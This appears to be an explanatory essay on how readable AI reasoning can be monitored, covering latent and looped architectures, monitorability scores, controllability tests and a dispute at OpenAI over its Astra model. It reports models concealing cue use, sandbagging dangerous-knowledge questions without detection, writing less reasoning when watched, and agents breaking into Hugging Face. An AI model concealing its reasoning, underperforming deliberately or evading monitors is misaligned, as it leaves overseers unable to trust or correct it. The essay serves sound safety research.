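Suppose a network has 60 layers and each step of a travel plan takes 10 of them, so the network can do six steps in one pass. A trip through five cities takes 20 steps to plan, so the network can't plan it in one pass. But if it writes "Lisbon to Porto by train, £25", the next pass can start from that result.

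Text is an inefficient way for a model to record its reasoning. Choosing one token from 100,000 options records at most about 17 bits, while the internal list behind that choice may contain thousands of numbers. Engineers would like to pass on more of that list and spend less time generating text. But this limit also makes the reasoning visible, because every result that returns to the model's first layer must pass through tokens that people can see.

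### Reasoning without words

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, removes the bottleneck. After the last layer, the model feeds the final list of numbers back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this several times, then returns to writing words. Each pass starts from the full result of the previous one, so the reasoning can be long and leave no text.

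*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares later methods of this kind with ordinary written reasoning. In one of its questions, a man writes 20 pages a day, and the model has to work out how long he will take to write three books of 400 pages. A model with readable reasoning writes 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 before giving the answer, while a latent model writes only "The answer is 60".

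On a standard set of such maths problems, small models that wrote out their steps got 62 per cent right, models that reasoned in internal numbers got about 56 per cent, and models that answered at once got 26 per cent. Latent reasoning therefore provided most of the benefit of written reasoning, and did so in fewer steps. At this scale the readable design is more accurate but slower, so its safety tax is the extra time and computation it needs.

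With recurrent depth, by contrast, the model still writes every token but repeats some or all of its layers first. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define the resulting depth as:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

A network with 8 fixed layers and 10 layers that it runs four times has an effective depth of 8 + 4 × 10 = 48. Ouro-2.6B, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Each loop reuses the same weights, so the model gets deeper without getting larger, but every token takes more computation.

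If the 60-layer travel planner ran its layers four times, its effective depth would be 240, enough for 24 steps. It could then complete the 20-step plan in a single pass and answer without writing out its reasoning. Unlike Coconut, which replaces written reasoning, recurrent depth only reduces the need for it, so the model might still write out its steps, as Ouro does, often for thousands of tokens.

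### When the text is necessary

For safety, it matters whether a model must write out its reasoning or merely tends to. If a task takes more steps than fit in one pass, the model has to put intermediate results into text or fail. When the task does fit, the model writes out reasoning only because it learned to in training. That text need not match the calculation, and a change in training could alter or remove it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the opportunity to read models' reasoning "fragile".

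Ticking the residents' discount box on a booking form takes almost no thought, so Clerk's model could do it without mentioning it. To defraud an airline over fifty bookings while keeping each one plausible, the model would probably need to write notes. Written reasoning should therefore protect better against elaborate plans than against simple misconduct. As models become able to do more in one pass, they can carry out more plans without notes.

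There is good evidence that optional reasoning can be unfaithful. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding a suggested answer to a question, for example as the user's guess. Ferreira and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that models often adopt the suggestion and then write an argument that never mentions it. Someone who read only the argument would think the model had worked out the answer itself. Even so, monitors that read such text have often done reasonably well at catching misbehaviour, because the text can be informative without always being faithful.

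### How to score monitorability

Wang and colleagues base their score on the same kind of test, asking each question with and without a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. If the model succeeds more often with the cue, some of those successes must be due to it. A second language model then flags answers whose reasoning includes a statement that the first model relied on the cue.

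The score compares the share of successes that the monitor flags with the share that it ought to flag:

monitorability score = share of successes flagged ÷ share of successes due to the cue (with a maximum of 1)

Suppose a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the cue and 30 per cent without it. The cue accounts for 60 of the 90 percentage points, or two-thirds of the successes. If the monitor flags 40 per cent of the successes, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.667 = 0.6, which means the monitor flags three-fifths as many answers as it should.

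The score has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect 1. OpenAI's main measure, g-mean², avoids this by multiplying the share of real cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything therefore gets zero. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for g-mean² in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

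### What extra loops did to Ouro

Researchers can change Ouro's number of loops without retraining it, so Wang and colleagues could test the effect of depth while keeping the weights the same. They ran two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at four loops (the normal setting), six and eight. In five of the eight question sets, the cue was the correct answer, and in the other three it was a condition the model was supposed to take into account. In the stress tests, the researchers also told the model to hide its use of the cue.

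Under those stress tests, scores fell on three of the eight sets with more loops. The table shows the smaller model's results when the researchers told it to conceal the cue.

| Questions | Score at four loops | Score at eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five sets, the scores stayed fairly stable. In one logic puzzle about matching students to chapter titles, the text referred to the user's guess 22 times at four loops, six times at six loops and not at all at eight, although the model gave essentially the same answer each time.

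Neither worse task performance nor shorter output explains the change in the score. Changes in the model's success rate did not correlate significantly with changes in the score, and the smaller Ouro averaged about 10,300 tokens per logic question at four loops and 10,600 at eight.

This is fairly good evidence that extra depth can make concealment easier, but only for some tasks and only in small models from one family. The logic set had just 50 questions, and the researchers used only those where the cue helped at every depth. Eight loops is twice Ouro's normal number, so part of the effect may come from running the model in an unusual way. A model trained with eight loops from the start might give a different result.

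Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models that were similar in number of weights, number of layers or effective depth. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. When the researchers told the models to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 79 per cent and the others ranged from 66 to 79. Without that instruction, Nanbeige scored 81 per cent, higher than all six.

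The comparison found no sign that looped models were systematically less monitorable, but it included only one looped model, with only two loops. The models also differed in their training data and methods, which could hide a real effect of looping or create a false one. In September 2026, Nick Kuhn and two co-authors reported that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they studied. The safest reading is that looping makes some concealment possible, and that training has a large influence on whether a model conceals anything.

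### Whether internal numbers could replace the text

If a model stops writing down its reasoning, people could try to read its internal numbers with a probe. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on versions of a language model with about a billion weights. One version answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in internal numbers. The researchers added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" and counted a model as relying on a hint if it made the model change its answer to match.

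The researchers always used the correct answer as the hint, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by looking for wrong answers. Some models rarely relied on hints at first, so the researchers trained them further until they did. The researchers then compared several monitors on maths problems and common-sense questions.

A probe that read the model's internal numbers as it answered was the most consistently accurate monitor, however the model had reasoned. In maths, a monitor that read the written steps could do as well, because the steps can plainly contradict the answer, as when a model calculates 60 and then answers 1,020. The written steps were less revealing on common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue plausibly for either side.

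The researchers also translated the latent reasoning back into words. A monitor trained on these translations caught up in maths but not on the common-sense questions. On new sets of questions, the monitors mostly kept their accuracy in maths but lost some on common sense. Overall, the type of task and the monitor's access to internal numbers mattered more than whether the reasoning was readable.

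This weakens the claim that latent reasoning makes a model impossible to monitor. But Ferreira and colleagues could label thousands of training examples for the probe by asking each question twice, with and without the hint. Nobody can collect thousands of real examples of an AI system planning a catastrophe, and a probe trained on staged examples may fail to detect real planning.

A probe also detects only what its designers chose to look for. Someone reading Clerk's reasoning could notice the residents' discount without being warned about false declarations. For now, probes seem more useful as a supplement to readable reasoning than as a replacement. OpenAI is investigating probes as one alternative to visible reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

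### Frontier models before Astra

The models in these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a larger set of tests, which fall into three kinds. Intervention tests change the input and check whether the reasoning reveals the effect. Process tests check whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. Outcome-property tests check whether it reveals something about the result, such as whether a piece of code cheats. Most frontier models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". In practical settings, reading a model's reasoning worked better than watching only its actions.

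According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's research also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. In a hypothetical example, if a large model books a trip with 1,000 tokens at 4p per thousand and a smaller model does it with 6,000 tokens at 1p per thousand, the booking costs 6p instead of 4p, and the monitor gets six times as much text.

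That extra 50 per cent is a safety tax, and the user also has to wait longer. Some jobs are too hard for the smaller model however long it reasons. But this option needs no new architecture, so a company that already sells models of several sizes could offer it at once.

In March 2026 OpenAI and university researchers added a test of chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes over 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model that can't follow harmless instructions like these would probably struggle to disguise a harmful plan.

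The results looked reassuring. Across 13 models, no current frontier model followed the instruction more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and one followed it only 0.1 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1 per cent, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difficulty was specific to reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions in 61.9 per cent of its final answers but only 2.7 per cent of its reasoning. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake, and then used it four more times.

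Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Models also had slightly more control when told that somebody was monitoring them. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and began publishing the figure for each new frontier model as an early warning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system card compares reasoning texts of similar length, because short ones are easier to control. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured 93 per cent in its own test of Astra's control over its reasoning.

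A model's written reasoning can have little to do with its answer. In one trial, the researchers asked three models which official was known as "the masked man on the white horse", and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol remarked on the strange instruction and named the man in their reasoning anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly. It had presumably retrieved the name without needing to write it down.

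The institute also measured what Astra can do without written reasoning, using a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Astra's horizon for maths problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Two independent researchers reported similar results in September 2026. Neel Nanda reported that Astra could solve complex problems without written reasoning, and Rohan Subramani reported that it did well on questions that require combining several facts.

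OpenAI then tested whether these abilities helped Astra evade monitors. The results depended heavily on what the monitor could see and how much thinking the task required.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Time horizon for maths without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate mistakes that a reader of the reasoning caught, after instructions to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
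| Secretly solved long maths problems without detection | No | No |

The deliberate mistakes in the third row were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge. Both models could underperform on request, but only Astra could do so without revealing it in its text. This matters because developers decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. Watching the model's actions wouldn't help much, since a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

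Actions are more informative when the task requires the model to act. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems while doing ordinary programming, a specialised monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly every attempt, while one that saw only the reasoning missed many more. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system detected problems but sometimes gave them too low a priority to alert the security team.

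Astra's behaviour also changed when nobody had asked it to hide anything. In one test, the researchers told it to attack a decoy system. When they added that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

In the test in the table's last row, OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve maths problems during a programming job. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Neither model could do this undetected. Astra solved some of the problems, but its reasoning or actions revealed the work every time. OpenAI therefore found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, and the danger still seems mostly confined to tasks it can do without much writing. Judging by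 the 30.9-minute figure, this is no longer a small category of tasks.

Most of these tests involved explicit instructions to misbehave, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules without being told to. The tests show what Astra could conceal if it had a reason to, which is what matters for a safeguard meant to work even if alignment fails. The decline has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the next system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

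### Why the decline happened

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how well models work without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write. OpenAI acknowledges that both are imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of its tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

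The study links the ability to work without writing to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture. Pretraining lowers perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct next token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to around 45 per cent.

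Models that are better at predicting text are plausibly also better at silent reasoning, because books and web pages often state a conclusion without the working, and a model that predicts the conclusion correctly has to do some of that working in one pass. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two abilities are strongly correlated, and asks every frontier laboratory to publish measurements of both.

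OpenAI found that control over written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. This seems to contradict its March study, in which controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as an open model went through reinforcement learning. But that model had 7 billion weights, and its training rewarded only correct answers to maths problems. Such training does not encourage a model to follow instructions about style. If the model's reasoning also got longer, that alone would have made it harder to control.

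Frontier laboratories use reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, including some that reward a model for following instructions closely. That skill could carry over to the model's reasoning. Both findings can therefore be right about the models studied, and the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. The March result was already weak evidence about frontier models, because nobody trains them only on maths.

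Training can reduce monitorability, but it can perhaps also restore some of it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three test models they tried, whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor by other researchers' methods. Training a model to satisfy a particular monitor could teach it to fool that monitor, and this method avoids doing so. But a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning would still be able to omit it.

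### How much of the decline comes from architecture

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), the engineer and writer Sebastian Raschka disputes that Astra writes less because of recurrent depth, which press reports say it uses. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation, summarises his view that a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

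Raschka's explanation accounts well for shorter reasoning, but not for all of the decline in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra is "significantly" less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. If fewer corrections explained the whole decline, texts of equal length from the two models should be about equally informative.

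The controllability figures give little support to the idea that architecture is the main explanation. The odds that a model followed an instruction about its reasoning rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, then about eightfold from Sol to Astra, the model at the centre of the reports about looping. Because the increase began before Astra, a sudden change of design isn't needed to explain it. Training seems the more likely cause, since extra loops don't obviously make a model better at following instructions about capital letters.

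Architecture is a stronger candidate for the jump in what Astra can do without writing, because extra depth leaves room for more steps. But according to Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth would give the travel planner 12 steps instead of 6, while the institute measured an almost ninefold increase over Sol in minutes of human work. The comparison is rough because those minutes don't translate directly into steps, but it suggests that better use of each layer contributed a good deal.

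Pretraining is a likely source of the rise in controllability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. Controllability was still very low in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then rose quickly. This timing is consistent with general capability driving the rise, although OpenAI changed other things over the same period.

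No one can cleanly separate the effects of capability and architecture, because a better architecture may also improve perplexity. If recurrent depth helps a model predict text, some of the apparent effect of capability is an indirect effect of the design. The available measurements aren't enough to assign a percentage to either. General capability and training probably account for most of the decline in monitorability and nearly all of the rise in controllability. Architecture probably accounts for a smaller part, mainly by letting models do more computation before they have to write.

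On this reading, a laboratory that gave up recurrent depth would keep its models more readable for a while, but further gains from pretraining would keep reducing this advantage. Using a smaller model that reasons for longer addresses both causes, because it limits how much the system can do in one pass, but every request would cost the laboratory more.

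## The campaign to keep AI reasoning readable and OpenAI's Astra

Using smaller models that reason at length would keep more of an AI system's reasoning in text, but it costs more, and no law required laboratories to do it. People who wanted AI reasoning to stay readable had to persuade the laboratories. Their campaign is the clearest example so far of steering AI design by argument. In July 2025 they named the kind of architecture that worried them, and in September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had built a mild form of it into Astra.

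### What researchers asked of developers in 2025

The campaign's main text is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by 41 researchers. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at the testing group Apollo Research. The others included Bengio, Dafoe, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Jasmine Wang, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo were also authors, so most of the people who later argued about Astra had started out in agreement. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. But all the authors wrote as individuals, and their employers had promised nothing.

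They asked frontier developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, unless the tests turn out to have no safety value.
3. Take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The request about decisions was very mild. Developers "might consider whether to proceed with a novel model architecture" that lacks monitorable reasoning, and then document their decision in the system card if they released the model. A company would have complied even if it considered the matter only briefly before going ahead, or if it used such a model only internally and told nobody.

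Korbak and his co-authors had reasons for caution besides needing competitors to sign. Nobody yet had a good measure of monitorability, so a firm threshold would have been arbitrary. They also thought that some training on the reasoning might make models much better aligned, and that an absolute promise not to train on it could rule this out. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies might then train models to write reasoning that looks respectable.

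### What the laboratories changed

Measurement improved quickly. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed having an ordinary language model score written reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A month later, Korbak (2025), who had joined OpenAI, gave a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in their system cards. OpenAI then published its own tests and began reporting how well each new frontier model controls its reasoning.

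The paper was only partly responsible. Several OpenAI researchers had helped write it, and the company already had its own research on the subject and a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during training.

That policy exists because grading a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide things. Suppose the model inside Clerk earns 10 points for a booking within budget and 6 for an honest booking slightly over it. It can get within budget by falsely ticking the residents' discount box, but a grader reads its reasoning and deducts 8 points if it mentions the false declaration. Ticking the box and saying so earns 2 points, booking honestly earns 6, and ticking the box without mentioning it earns 10. The model therefore scores highest by committing fraud and leaving it out of its reasoning, even though the deduction was meant to discourage fraud.

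In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that it had accidentally broken its own rule. In some training runs, the software that assigned rewards had taken the written reasoning into account. The mistake affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the rule.

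The non-profit Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A company has little reason to report breaking a rule that nobody cares about, so OpenAI's disclosure suggests that the norm had some influence. But OpenAI noticed the problem only after building an automated system to look for it, and outsiders had no way to discover it independently. Two laboratories that supported the norm had broken it by accident, and deliberate violations would be even harder to detect.

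### The report about Astra

The argument over architecture began inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, AI company staff discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer with fewer written steps, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models. Balesni, by then at OpenAI, posted a link to it in a company channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

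On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and that Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with a string of swear words.

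They were mostly alarmed by what might come next. Some researchers wanted a norm that no company should ever give up monitorability for performance, and such a norm is easiest to defend before anyone has broken it. A ban on loops is clearer than a limit on their number, because a limit needs a threshold and each company can argue that its next model goes only slightly over it. If a company made each of its next four models 50 per cent deeper than the last, the fourth would be about five times as deep as today's.

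AI developers also have a financial incentive to go further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) points out that recurrent depth can reduce the computing power each request needs, and that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to the Journal, he also called the reporting "confused" and said he worried that it could start a race to build models nobody can monitor. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

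| Claim | Who made it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models | OpenAI, in the system card | Confirmed |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source, through The Information | Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Stated as a ratio, without giving either model's depth |
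| Recurrent depth is why Astra is harder to monitor | Critics, as an inference | Its November study links some changes in architecture to reasoning without text |

Some later coverage, including an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, treats it as established that Astra uses recurrent depth. That may well be true, but Pachocki didn't confirm it in his reply.

A factor of two still leaves Astra far short of a model that reasoned entirely in its internal numbers, which could be thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. But ordinary models have become deeper very slowly. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* estimates that even a doubling through looping would equal years of the usual growth. Pachocki seems right that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. His critics also seem right that the step was large by past standards, if the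 report is accurate.

### Whether readable reasoning is worth defending

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling safely at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards.

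Pachocki also accepted that monitoring the chain of thought is becoming less effective. RBC-Ukraine lists his reasons: models are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, interacting more with other AI systems, and getting cleverer without putting their thoughts into words. Only the last reason is obviously connected to depth.

This raises the serious objection that, if readable reasoning is going to fail anyway, companies might do better to spend their effort on a safeguard that will last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved, and that advanced models might learn to disguise the reasoning they did write. A company that promised to keep its architecture readable might also feel safer than it was.

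Even a temporary safeguard can be very useful. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Understanding AI, much of what people know about the attack comes from the reasoning the agents wrote down. If the agents had reasoned silently, investigators would still have had a record of the agents' actions and messages, but much less evidence of why the agents acted.

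Suppose readable reasoning would stay useful for three more years with ordinary architectures, but for only one if companies added more loops. Avoiding the loops would then leave two extra years to catch dangerous behaviour and develop other ways of monitoring, which could help a lot if researchers use the time for that. This argument gives little support for relying on readable reasoning alone, but few campaigners have proposed doing so.

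The essay also bears on whether anyone can steer AI. *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI could improve its models' mathematics with more effort but prioritizes AI that can do AI research. If a laboratory chooses which abilities to develop first, it can presumably also choose to give readable reasoning more weight.

### Three dismissals and an open letter

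Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had all been pressing it to preserve monitorability. According to the Journal, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the researcher on Signal.

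The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her requests to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

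In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had acted within the working norms of the time. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to the press. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three worried the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with people elsewhere. They also wanted clear rules about how staff may work with outside organisations.

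OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. The company said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details of the breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

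The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that had punished its critics would be unlikely to admit it, but a company with good grounds for the firings might also keep quiet, for legal reasons or to protect the people involved. OpenAI says it supports the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. How it treats the next employee who objects will be better evidence.

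The two sides' positions on monitorability also differ more than they seem to. The researchers wrote that frontier companies should not do anything that further reduces monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but a company can hold that view and still wait for the others to commit first.

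### What a limit on hidden reasoning would measure

A commitment needs a test that separates the designs it allows from the ones it forbids. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in March 2026, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a system can complete without passing through readable text. Redwood developed the idea into a more exact definition, and estimates the depth of a standard transformer as roughly:

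depth = layers × (4 × log₂ *w* + log₂ *n* + 17)

Here *w* is how many numbers the model holds for each token, and *n* is how many tokens it can take in at once. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add up a list in pairs, so 8 numbers take 3 rounds and 16 take 4.

If the 60-layer travel planner holds 8,192 numbers for each token and can read 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer then has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole network has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. A network that runs its layers repeatedly, or that reasons in internal numbers as Coconut does, multiplies this total.

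| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 10,320 |
| 120 layers, run once | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, run four times | 20,640 |
| 60 layers with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,160,000 |

Redwood found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that. A limit of 34,000 would therefore allow almost every model on the market and clearly rule out long latent reasoning. But it would also allow our planner to loop four times, and would probably have allowed Astra. A limit low enough to stop modest looping would also rule out some ordinary models, because running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once.

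The measure is useful to companies because they can calculate the depth before spending money on training. But it misses later training that makes the text less informative, and a switch from text to internal numbers in messages between agents that are already deeply recurrent. It can also raise false alarms. Redwood attributes the high figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, because the calculations responsible for it are very small.

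A company could instead measure what a model can do without reasoning in text. This is closer to the real concern, but a fixed limit would be hard to stay within, because almost any improvement in a model also raises this ability. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests comparing gains in this ability with gains in overall ability. Suppose past models that gained 10 points on a general index of ability also gained 6 points when they had to answer without reasoning in text. If a new architecture adds 10 points overall and 18 without text, it has increased hidden reasoning three times as much as usual for the same overall gain. Testers would first have to train the model extensively on tasks without written reasoning, since it might otherwise perform below its ability, perhaps deliberately.

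A limit on depth would not restrain pretraining, which probably contributed more than architecture to the loss of readable reasoning. OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, its measure of how badly a model predicts text, to control the pace of the whole industry, as Mowshowitz reported in November. That would restrain pretraining, but it would slow readable and unreadable models alike.

### Who could check

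Open models, which include many of the leading Chinese ones, have public designs, so anyone with the skills can work out their depth. Redwood, for example, reported that Kimi K3 has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, and considers the change responsible somewhat concerning. Outsiders cannot check models whose designs are secret, including those of the American laboratories whose staff wrote the 2025 paper.

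Redwood's proposal is meant to work around this secrecy. Companies would report the rough depths of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including those they use only internally. An outside evaluator could confirm the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs, as long as employees could also report problems to the evaluator directly. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade off monitorability against performance, and let outsiders run tests in which a model tries to do something forbidden without revealing it in its reasoning.

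The companies' current arrangements fall short of this. In October Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but it listed model architectures among the things employees should not share with them. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, adds that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay and already has a business partnership with.

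Companies have good reason to protect the details of their designs, but a rough figure for depth reveals very little about them. Redwood suggests expressing it as a multiple of an open model's depth. Pachocki had already published a ratio of this kind when it helped OpenAI's case, which makes it harder to argue that such ratios must stay secret.

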